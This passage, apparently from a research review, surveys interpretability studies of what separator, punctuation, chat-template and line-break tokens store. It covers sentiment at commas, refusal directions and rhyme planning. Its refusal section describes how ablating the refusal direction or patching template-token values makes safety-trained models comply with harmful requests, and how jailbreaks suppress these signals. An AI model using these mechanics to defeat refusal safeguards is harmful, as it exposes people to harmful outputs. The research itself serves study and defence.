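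A model trained this way can reach distant text only through separators, so it has to compress each segment into its separator. The results show that separators can hold a useful summary, but only the experiment without retraining gives evidence on whether an ordinary model already puts one there. Chen and colleagues suggest that it does, because separators are so common in training text that they have high attention scores with other tokens and therefore take in more information. This explanation doesn't distinguish the attention a separator receives from the attention it gives to other tokens, and only the latter can bring information into the separator.

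### Swapping the contents of a comma

The best causal evidence concerns sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the story ends with "John feels very". They measured the difference between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous".

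They then patched in value vectors from a version of the story with the feelings reversed, holding the attention weights fixed so that the model could not stop attending to the altered commas. Patching the whole phrase about each person's feelings, including its comma, reduced the score difference by 75%. Patching only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and patching only the comma reduced it by 37%, so the commas contributed about as much as all the words before them. If the commas were empty sinks, patching them would have had no effect, because their contents would be the same whether John loved parties or hated them.

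The model relied more on the punctuation when more text followed it. In a version where each phrase ended in a period, Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles after the phrase, then measured the effects of patching the period and of patching the words. The ratio of the period's effect to the words' effect was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. The distances were short and there was only one story template, but the trend fits the larger losses on BABILong.

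They also tested real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, using only reviews that had a comma and that the model classified correctly. When they removed the residual-stream direction that represents sentiment from every token and layer, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half of the full effect. The commas' share was smaller when measured by the difference in scores, which fell by 18% with removal at commas and by 71% with removal everywhere. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

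In another run, they replaced each comma's vector with the average comma vector from the whole dataset, and accuracy fell by 19 points. The average vector should still work as an attention sink, so the drop suggests that the model needed something specific to each review.

Sentiment also collects at tokens other than punctuation. In GPT-2 Small, given a review followed by "Conclusion: This movie is", attention heads wrote the sentiment to the word "movie", and later heads read it from there. In the party stories, Pythia also gathered information at the second mention of the name and at "feels". Sentiment is also a simple property, close to a single number, so a comma that stores "John is negative about this" holds much less than a full summary of the clause.

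### Decoding the next paragraph from a line break

A double line break might hold more, since it ends a paragraph. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode the next paragraph from only Llama 3.2 3B's vectors at the break. In one method, they copied these vectors into a prompt containing only a begin-of-text marker and a double line break, and let the model continue. In the other, they trained a linear map from the vectors to the input of a separate text decoder.

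They compared the decoded text with the real next paragraph using text embeddings, where a higher similarity means closer meaning.

| Source of the text | Average similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Copied vectors | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map | 0.55 |
| Model with the full earlier text | 0.82 |

The line break was thus about as useful as seeing the first five tokens of the paragraph. The linear map recovered the topic, or a closely related one, 76% of the time, but it seldom got the details right. For a paragraph about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, it produced one about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne. Copying the vectors recovered the topic less reliably but matched supporting details more often (15% of the time, compared with 3% for the linear map).

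Pochinkov and colleagues then looked for where the next topic appears. They switched to Gemma 2 9B because Llama 3 can merge a period and a double line break into one token. Across 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity between the decoded text and the second paragraph was 0.12 for tokens before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. In one example, where a paragraph on blockchain preceded one on Mayan architecture, similarity to the blockchain paragraph fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25 at the break.

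The decoded text was closer to the next paragraph than to the one that had just ended, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the summary hypothesis. The method may favour this result, since a model that continues from a line break will write what comes next. A summary of the old paragraph could still be present in the cached keys and values without affecting the continuation.

The line break itself seems to have some influence. When Pochinkov and colleagues put a double line break in place of an ordinary token five places before the real break, similarity to the second paragraph at that position was 0.45. Five places after the real break it was 0.31, and the results varied widely. They conclude that an inserted break can trigger information about the next paragraph in some cases but not in general.

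In a related experiment, the prompt asked for a paragraph on cleaning a house and then one on either kidney disease or monster trucks. Mixing vectors from the two versions showed that layers 25 to 35 of Gemma's 42 had the most influence on the decoded topic. The prompt had already named that topic, so the model may only have retrieved it at the break. None of these experiments altered the break in the original conversation to see whether the next paragraph changed. Pochinkov and colleagues leave open whether the model depends on what they decoded.

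### When the same mark is a sink and when it is a store

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, found that the importance of punctuation differed greatly between models on the same task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then zeroed either the vectors at periods and question marks or all the other vectors. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

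The GPT-2 figure is less impressive than it looks because the question mark accounted for most of the effect in the later layers. In the example puzzle, the question mark is the last token, where the model would have to assemble its answer anyway. Zeroing also creates states that never occur in normal use. At layer 4, GPT-2 did well when only the question mark was left, and worse as Chauhan and colleagues restored more of the other words without the periods.

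Their swaps are more informative. They replaced the vector at the period after "Dave is nice" with the one from the period after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the answer matched the swapped-in sentence about 20% of the time at most layers and about 60% at layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had little effect in Gemma at any layer. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the vectors at the sentence's words lost most of its effect at around the same depth, as expected if the information had moved to the period. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that Gemma differs because of its context length or because it learned from a larger model, but the three models differ in too many ways to tell.

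A mark can also play both roles within one model. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, studied BERT, an older model whose tokens can attend in both directions. A head's output is $AT$, where $A$ is the matrix of attention weights and $T$ has one row for each token, holding what that token would add to the residual stream. Some part of $A$ may cancel out when multiplied by $T$. Brunner and colleagues split it off:

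$$A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}, \qquad A^{\parallel}T = 0, \qquad AT = A^{\perp}T$$

They call $A^{\perp}$ the effective attention. If a sink's row in $T$ is zero, all the weight on it belongs to $A^{\parallel}$ and is absent from the effective attention. The weighted contributions of different tokens can also cancel. The rows of $T$ span at most 64 dimensions in BERT, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 64 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output.

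BERT's raw attention to punctuation peaks sharply between layers 10 and 12, but Brunner and colleagues found that this peak does not affect the output. Periods and commas still generally received more effective attention than BERT's special markers, so some of the attention to punctuation did carry content.

To decide between the two roles, the auditor can use the same patching test as for idle tokens. The auditor swaps the punctuation mark's contents between two texts that differ in one property and holds the attention weights fixed, as in the party stories. The result applies only to the model, layer and property tested, so a comma that passes no sentiment to later tokens may still pass on who the sentence was about.

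## Checking whether template tokens hold the decision to refuse

A model with safety training declines some requests, usually in the first few words of its reply ("Sorry, I cannot help with that"). Refusal is the best-studied decision at role-delimiter tokens because refusals are easy to count and researchers can compare each harmful request with a harmless one. A template token that passed on a refusal would shape the whole reply, whereas the comma in the party stories passed on how one person felt.

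Most of this research builds on the refusal direction. As Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *HARC*, Arditi and colleagues found it in 2024 by comparing the residual stream at the post-instruction tokens for harmful and harmless requests. If $\bar{h}$ is the average vector at one layer and template token, the direction is

$$r = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

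Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Dividing the difference, (4, 0), by its length, 4, gives $r$ = (1, 0). Removing the direction from a vector means subtracting its component along $r$, which here sets the first number to zero. Arditi and colleagues found that models stopped refusing harmful requests when the direction was removed, and refused harmless ones when it was added.

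Researchers still use this method. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) takes the direction from the last-token vectors of 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts.

These results don't show that the template tokens hold the decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues measured the direction at those tokens but removed it at every token, so the model may have relied on it at other tokens. What the direction represents is also unclear. Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect the harm in the request, the coming refusal or both.

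### Swapping the contents of the template tokens

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong and colleagues tested whether template tokens hold the decision to refuse. They used six models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They took harmful requests from a published test set and paired each with a harmless request of the same number of tokens. They made separate pairs for each model because models split text into tokens differently. Equal lengths keep the token positions aligned and rule out length as the cause of a change in attention.

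They first measured where each head attends from the last position of the prompt, $T$. For a region $R$, either the request or the template tokens after it, they added up the head's attention weights and averaged the totals over $N$ requests:

$$\alpha_R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i \in R} A^{(j)}_{T,i}, \qquad \delta_R = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $A^{(j)}_{T,i}$ is the attention weight from position $T$ to position $i$ in request $j$. A head that puts 20% of its attention on the template for harmless requests and 50% for harmful ones has a shift $\delta$ of 0.30. Across the six models, the heads with large shifts mostly attended more to the template and less to the request when the request was harmful. One head in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request but to "assistant" in the header for a harmful one.

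The table gives the average shifts in two of the models.

| Region | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before the request | +0.153 | +0.005 |
| of which the first token | +0.150 | +0.0003 |
| Request | −0.178 | −0.050 |
| Template after the request | +0.025 | +0.045 |

In Llama 3, 90% of the attention that shifts away from the request goes to the template after it. In Llama 2, 84% goes to the first token. Leong and colleagues suggest that the Llama 2 heads use the first token as an attention sink, so that a harmful request switches them off. This could also explain some of the extra attention to template tokens in Llama 3.

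Their patching experiment shows that this cannot be the full explanation. To measure quickly whether the model was about to comply, they subtracted the average final-layer vector at position $T$ for harmful requests from the average for harmless ones. The component of a new vector along this difference is its compliance score, $m$. The score separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy on held-out data.

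They then ran the last template token of a harmful prompt while replacing the value vectors it reads from earlier positions. In one condition, the replacements covered the request, and in the other, they covered the template tokens between the request and position $T$. In the Llama 3 prompt about France, these would be positions 6 to 11 and positions 12 to 15. The replacements came from the harmless partner. The effect of a patch is the share of the gap between the two prompts that it closes:

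$$\frac{m(\text{patched}) - m(\text{harmful})}{m(\text{harmless}) - m(\text{harmful})}$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the model's score was the same as for the harmless request. Leong and colleagues ranked the heads by the effect of patching both regions together, then patched each region separately, adding heads in that order. Patching the template in a few heads raised the score substantially. Patching the request had much less effect, and in most models a wide gap remained however many heads they patched.

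The information about harm must originally come from the request. When Leong and colleagues patched the request, the template tokens kept the vectors the model had already computed from the harmful version. The small effect shows that the last token gets little of this information directly from the words of the request and most of it through the four tokens in between. The researchers left position $T$ unpatched because a patch there would have changed the score almost automatically.

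The compliance score may measure harmfulness instead of the decision to refuse, because it comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests. To check actual behaviour, Leong and colleagues kept the replaced template values in place while the model wrote its reply. They used one set of requests to choose the share of heads to patch and another to test the effect. With the patch, the models complied with many requests that they would normally refuse. They did so about as often as under published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), and sometimes more often. Both Llama 3 models resisted the jailbreaks fairly well but not the patch.

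The paired requests differ in subject as well as harmfulness, so a patch can transfer information about the subject along with the decision. For example, Llama 3 8B began its reply to a harmful request with "A simple math problem!", apparently because the harmless request in the pair was about mathematics, and then answered the harmful request. The template tokens shaped the opening of the reply, but the model must have taken the subject of the rest from the harmful request itself.

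Punctuation in the prompt can also help carry the decision to refuse. Leong and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a harmful and a harmless prompt that both ended in a quotation mark, and patched one position at a time. Patching the quotation mark had a strong effect in the middle layers, much like patching the template tokens after it. This fits the finding that some models store information at punctuation. An auditor who patches only the template may therefore miss some of the positions that carry the decision.

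### Using template probes on the reply

Leong and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3 8B's template tokens to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them to the first 50 tokens of harmful and harmless replies. Probes from the early and late layers transferred badly, but those from the middle layers, around layer 14, remained fairly accurate across all 50 tokens. This suggests that the signal in the middle layers is not unique to template tokens.

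They also used the probes to intervene. Whenever the probe classed a token of the reply as harmful, they added the harmful direction to the residual stream, which tends to trigger a refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the success rates of three jailbreaks from between 62% and 94% to between 0% and 12%. In Llama 3 8B, one of the three never worked, and the success rates of the other two fell from 30% to 3% and from 57% to 16%. These results show that the model can act on the same signal after the template has ended, but they don't measure how often the method would interrupt a harmless reply.

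In Llama 3 8B, successful jailbreaks reduced the share of vectors that the probes classed as harmful at every template position. When jailbreaks failed, the share started low but rose sharply in the middle layers at the last few positions. Leong and colleagues regard reliance on these few tokens as a weakness, because a prompt that disturbs them can stop the model from refusing. They don't claim that every safety-trained model has this weakness.

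### Harmfulness at one token and refusal at another

Separating a request's harmfulness from the model's decision to refuse requires cases where the two don't match. For *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models accepted and harmless requests that the models refused. They then checked whether the vectors for these cases lay closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for accepted harmless ones.

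| Request | Model's reply | Closer average at the last token of the request | Closer average at the last template token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Accepts | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless | Refuses | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The vectors group by harmfulness at the end of the request, but by whether the model will refuse at the end of the template. Both positions come after the full request, so the difference reflects processing inside the template rather than additional request text. Zhao and colleagues compared the two positions because Llama 2 may stop refusing a request when the closing template marker is missing. That observation alone is weak evidence that the template tokens hold the decision, since removing the marker also leaves the prompt in an unfamiliar format, which could itself change the model's behavior.

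Part of the result at the last template token is automatic, because the final vector there determines the first word of the reply, and refusals usually begin with different words from acceptances. The late layers must therefore reflect the choice, however the model made it. Two findings about earlier tokens are more informative. Vectors at the last token of the request group by harmfulness even when the model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, and Leong and colleagues could change the outcome through the template tokens before the last one.

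Taking the difference of averages at the last token of the request gives a harmfulness direction, which differs from the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed its internal signal of harmfulness, and they used that signal to build a detector of unsafe requests.

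Some of that signal may exist before safety training. The exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo* tested directions from checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo, an open model, by adding them to the finished chat model. Directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect, while those from any later checkpoint had a much larger one. So a pretrained model already seems to represent something close to harmfulness, and later training makes that representation more effective at changing what the model does.

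### The reply-inversion test

Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so refusal rates can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which a harmful request calls for an agreeable answer. They followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. They then steered the model by adding a direction to its residual stream or subtracting it. The slides for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* list the typical answers for harmful and harmless requests.

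| Request | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | None | No |
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | Certainly |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | No |
| Harmful (making a bomb) | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | No |
| Harmful | Refusal direction added | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer as a changed judgement about the request would. The refusal direction seems to act differently. Adding it to the cake request leaves the answer at "No", whereas making the request seem harmful would produce "Certainly". The refusal direction does affect this task, because adding it to the bomb request changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No". Making the bomb request seem more harmful is very unlikely to explain that change, since the correct answer would still be "Certainly".

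One objection to this test is that the inverted task counts the answer "No" as a refusal, whereas the ordinary experiments count replies with a phrase such as "Sorry". A model that correctly says a cake recipe is harmless therefore counts as refusing, even though someone who declined to help would not answer the question at all. On this view, the refusal direction failed to produce a refusal, which casts doubt on whether it should be called a refusal direction.

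The objection is limited because the task told the model to choose between two words. Zhao and colleagues also use "refusal" fairly narrowly, describing the direction as one that triggers words with the meaning of refusal, and "No" fits that description. The test still separates the two directions, but it leaves open whether the last template token holds a decision to decline or only a tendency to begin with a negative word. In ordinary use the two would look the same. To distinguish them, one could ask the model an open question about harm and check whether steering makes it decline to answer.

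### Whether the decision is final when the reply begins

Even if the template tokens pass on a decision, the model may revise it while writing. Chua and colleagues looked for a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in both the prompt and the reply, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They computed the prompt directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, reading harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the template. In Llama, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and much less similar in layers 20 to 28. An auditor who compared them only in the middle layers might conclude that they were the same.

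They also examined three types of successful jailbreak at layer 27. One type left the harmfulness signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal, as Zhao and colleagues had found for some jailbreaks. Another suppressed both. The third suppressed the harmfulness signal while the refusal direction was active at the template, yet the model complied. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal signal at this token determines whether the model refuses.

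Chua and colleagues averaged the vectors over the first 32 tokens of the reply. They took one direction from the difference between harmful and benign replies, and another from the difference between refusals and harmful replies. The harmfulness signal was strong during successful jailbreaks of two types and weaker in the third, even where no such signal had appeared in the prompt. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it. But harmful and benign replies also differ in vocabulary and subject, so the harmfulness direction may partly reflect those differences.

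They then fine-tuned the models so that both signals would be active together. If $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine similarity between the vector at the last token of the request and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the corresponding value for refusal at the template token, the penalty on a harmful request is

$$\max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is now a target level. The penalty disappears only when both similarities reach the target. On harmless requests, the training penalises any positive value of either. A similar penalty applies to the reply, because a constraint on the prompt alone cannot catch requests whose harmfulness shows up only during writing. The average success rate of jailbreaks fell to about a fifth of its original level in both models. The same training also rewarded written refusals directly, so this drop does not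 measure how much the template token contributed.

The location is harder to identify in conversations with several turns. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in conversations that gradually become harmful. They measured how well a harmfulness direction separated these conversations from benign ones. Separation improved in later turns and was best with the full history. It was generally worse when they removed the history or put the whole conversation into a single user message, which suggests that turn boundaries may matter as well as the words.

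Husieva and Alvarez used a direction for whether an attack succeeded as a stand-in for refusal, and the harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with it. They conclude that these attacks do not work by hiding the harm from the model. But their measurements are correlational, and the position they chose for refusal may have weakened the signal. They read refusal at the end-of-turn marker, whereas Zhao and colleagues read it at the last token of the prompt. These are positions 12 and 16 in the Llama 3 example, and the decision may still be forming between them. Husieva and Alvarez's abstract also places the growing separation at the end-of-turn marker, while their methods take the harmfulness directions from the token before it.

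The clearest case of a decision that is not complete at the template comes from Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages, which Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. Unlike the other models, it has a mixture-of-experts architecture, which sends each token through a few of many specialised networks. It also writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the middle layers, the harmfulness direction was nearly the same across languages, with a similarity of about 0.9 between English and the Indian languages. The change in the residual stream that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer.

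Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 in a single pass and used the logit lens to follow its effect on a refusal word. Compared with no steering, the word's log-probability was 1.7 higher at layer 10, 0.6 higher at layer 14, and 1.3 lower at the last layer. When they added the direction again at every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously accepted and 4% of harmless ones. With a random direction of the same size, it refused only about 13% of the harmful requests.

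In this model, then, a refusal develops as the model writes. That is less surprising because the token after the template begins a chain of reasoning instead of the answer, and Kompella and Mahajan say that a model without such reasoning may behave differently. They found a similar arrangement of late components for and against refusal in a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but did not test whether its refusals also develop during writing. They also found that the direction separating refusals from acceptances was easy to decode at the output, but adding it caused refusals at most once in five attempts.

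These results don't conflict with those of Leong and colleagues. In the models they patched, the decision whether to refuse passes through the template tokens, and changing the activations there can reverse it. But the model already represents harmfulness before the template, and it can still act on that information while writing the reply. An auditor who finds a causally active site at a template token can intervene there, but the model also represents or makes the decision elsewhere.

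### Changing the role tag around the same text

Role markers can also affect behaviour without holding a decision, by changing how the model treats the text they label. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, using mistakes instead of harmful requests. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and kept only the tasks where the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to check its work. In the other conditions, before asking, they presented an exact copy of the claim as a user message, as tool output, or in a block labelled as memory within a system message. The table shows how often selected models explicitly identified the claim as wrong, with 30 tasks per model.

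| Model and task | Only in its own reasoning | User message | Tool output | Memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

The best role raised the rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by a statistically significant 23 to 93 percentage points. The other two already had high rates. On tasks that Qwen2.5 72B had solved correctly, it adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from outside. A single instruction to treat the memory as true raised the rate for outside claims to 70%.

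Repeating the claim could raise the rate regardless of how the copy is labeled. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning, which raised the rate by only 7 points. They also varied the wrapping for Qwen2.5 72B. The rate was 17% with no copy, 33% with the copy in plain brackets, 40% in a meaningless pair of tags, and 70% in the memory block. Moving the copy from the meaningless tags to the memory block changes both the role and the word in the tag. A nonsense word in a system message did worse than "memory", so the role alone probably does not account for the full 30-point increase.

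The study measures whether a model points out an error, not whether it refuses. The label did not improve the final answers much, because the models often worked out the correct result without mentioning the mistake. A probe on the final layer could not predict which mistakes a model would flag, so the mechanism is still unknown.

A header comes before the claim, so it cannot hold information about the claim, but it can influence how the model processes every token of it. The marker that ends the message can hold a judgement about the claim. Chen and colleagues changed the whole wrapping at once, so their results do not distinguish between these two effects. An auditor could separate them by patching. For instance, the claim's tokens could attend to the cached header of a user message while the closing marker keeps the vectors it had when the claim was part of the model's own reasoning.

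## Checking for planning at line breaks and turn boundaries

A refusal usually shows in the first words of a reply, but a plan concerns text the model will write later. A test for planning therefore has to cover the words leading up to that text as well as the text itself.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning. First, the model must internally represent a later word or idea more than one token before writing it, and that representation must cause the model to write it. They call this forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write a lead-in that suits the word, which they call backward planning. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next anyway, so this is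 only forward planning.

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires a little planning because the choice depends on the next word. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen studied this using features, the units of an auxiliary network that imitates the model's MLPs. Only a few features are active at once, and each tends to match one recognisable concept. Qwen3 14B chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

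That plan reaches one word ahead. A rhyming couplet allows a test over a whole line, because the first line sets the rhyme sound and the model has to write several words of the second line before the rhyming word. It could choose that word when it reaches the end of the line, or choose it first and write the line to lead up to it.

### Candidate rhymes at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, often chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced "rabbit" back through a network of 30 million features. Features for the rhyme sound were active at the word "it", and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line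 break, before the model had written any of the second line.

To test whether the model used these features, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, intervening on one token at a time. The intervention affected the final word only at the line break.

The plan also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which lead to phrases such as "like a". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different lead-in that suited "habit". This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

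The injections show that the model can follow a plan someone else supplies. The suppression experiments are better evidence that it makes its own plans, but they rest on a few examples. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their features miss some plans or the model doesn't always plan. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, notes that Lindsey and colleagues give no steering strengths or baseline probabilities. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the experiment on Claude, so they have turned to open models.

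### A worked procedure with probes and patches

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses only probes and activation patching. It tests 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Token positions are numbered relative to the line break, which is position 0. Gemma splits the comma and the line break at the end of the first line into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them into one. The word that sets the rhyme, such as "fright", is therefore at position −2 in Gemma and −1 in the others.

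They started with probes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, and each model under test wrote its own second line for them. For each layer and position, Ma and Rui trained a linear probe on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word that the model would produce, and tested it on the other 200. If $h$ is the residual stream vector, the probe gives every vocabulary entry a probability:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

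As a control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily as the probes predicted tokens further ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyme also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but the probe at the break predicted it far better than the control probes predicted tokens at that distance.

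They also compared the line break with later positions. Every token in the second line can attend to the first line, so information that merely spreads forward should be about as easy to decode there. In the largest model of each family, however, probes at the rhyme word and the line break were clearly more accurate than those in the second line. In Gemma-3, the largest accuracy gap between the break and the next token grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models up to 8B, the gap was not distinguishable from zero.

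This still doesn't show planning. The line break may attend to "fright" and pick up its sound without any later token using the result. A probe that detects the sound can also predict "night" or "light" before the model has chosen between them, so it may mostly be decoding the word just written.

Patching tests whether the model uses the information. Ma and Rui paired prompts whose first lines ended in different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". At one position and layer at a time, they replaced the activations in the "fright" run with those from the "fear" run, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". For each of five pairs, they sampled 20 completions per layer. The prompts also supplied the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the line break was not the last token and a patch there could not work simply by determining the next word.

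In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word redirected the rhyme in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break became effective at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it redirected 63% of the lines. The model had moved the information it needed from the rhyme word to the break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word worked throughout the layers and patching the break rarely did, so these models keep reading the rhyme from the word itself.

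The table shows how often lines took the new rhyme when Ma and Rui patched every layer at once.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the comma in Gemma-3-27B had almost no effect, so being near the end of the line was not enough. Steering gave the same overall result. Adding the average difference between two rhyme sounds at Gemma's line break in layers 30 to 40 redirected 85% to 95% of lines. Steering at the line break had almost no effect in the other two large models.

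Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that move the rhyme to the break. Patching single heads had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by their attention from the break to the rhyme word and patched the top-ranked heads together. Patching up to three heads had almost no effect, but patching five redirected 46% of lines. The three highest-ranked heads put at least 95% of their attention on the rhyme word.

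A stricter test isolated the path from the rhyme word through these heads. Ma and Rui first changed only the rhyme word's vector and saved the heads' resulting outputs at the break. Inserting those outputs into an otherwise unmodified run redirected 57% of lines, compared with 63% when they replaced the break's whole vector. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. All five heads are in layers 28 and 30, just below the layers where patching the break works best. Ma and Rui used high attention, which is weak evidence on its own, only to choose which heads to patch.

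The main weakness is the small number of prompt pairs. The 100 completions behind each figure come from the same five pairs, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. Ma and Rui give a 95% interval of 48% to 78% for the 63% figure. The difference from the other models is much too large for this uncertainty to explain, but the share that the five heads account for is much less certain, and the model may use different heads for other rhymes. Ma and Rui also checked only the final rhymes, not whether the words before them suited the new rhyme, so they demonstrated forward planning at the line break but not backward planning.

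### Why the studies disagree about how common planning is

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a much broader conclusion, finding planning in all 23 open models they tested, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered a single token of each prompt with 1.5 times the difference between the average vectors for two rhyme sounds. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

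The two studies therefore agree about the line break in the largest Gemma 3 model, but differ over whether a representation at the rhyme word counts as a plan. Steering "sick" towards "pain" may only make the model process the first line as if it had ended in "pain". A model that improvised would then also rhyme with "pain" when it reached the end of the second line.

Maar and colleagues have better evidence from the words between the line break and the rhyme. They took a second line that a model had written, removed its last word and the whole first line, which had set the rhyme, and asked the model to fill in the ending. All the models restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance. When the models were steered toward a new rhyme, the words leading up to it suited it about as well as the original words had suited the old rhyme. In one example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "bathed in a golden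 light" instead of "where true joy will sing".

Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning when Qwen3 models wrote couplets. In the larger models, which normally rhymed about 60% of the time, swapping the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line changed the rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no easier to produce than the original words did.

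The difference may come from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer while the model chose its last word, which pushes the model towards the new rhyme regardless of the lead-in. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the lead-in could help. A small effect would be easier to detect in their version.

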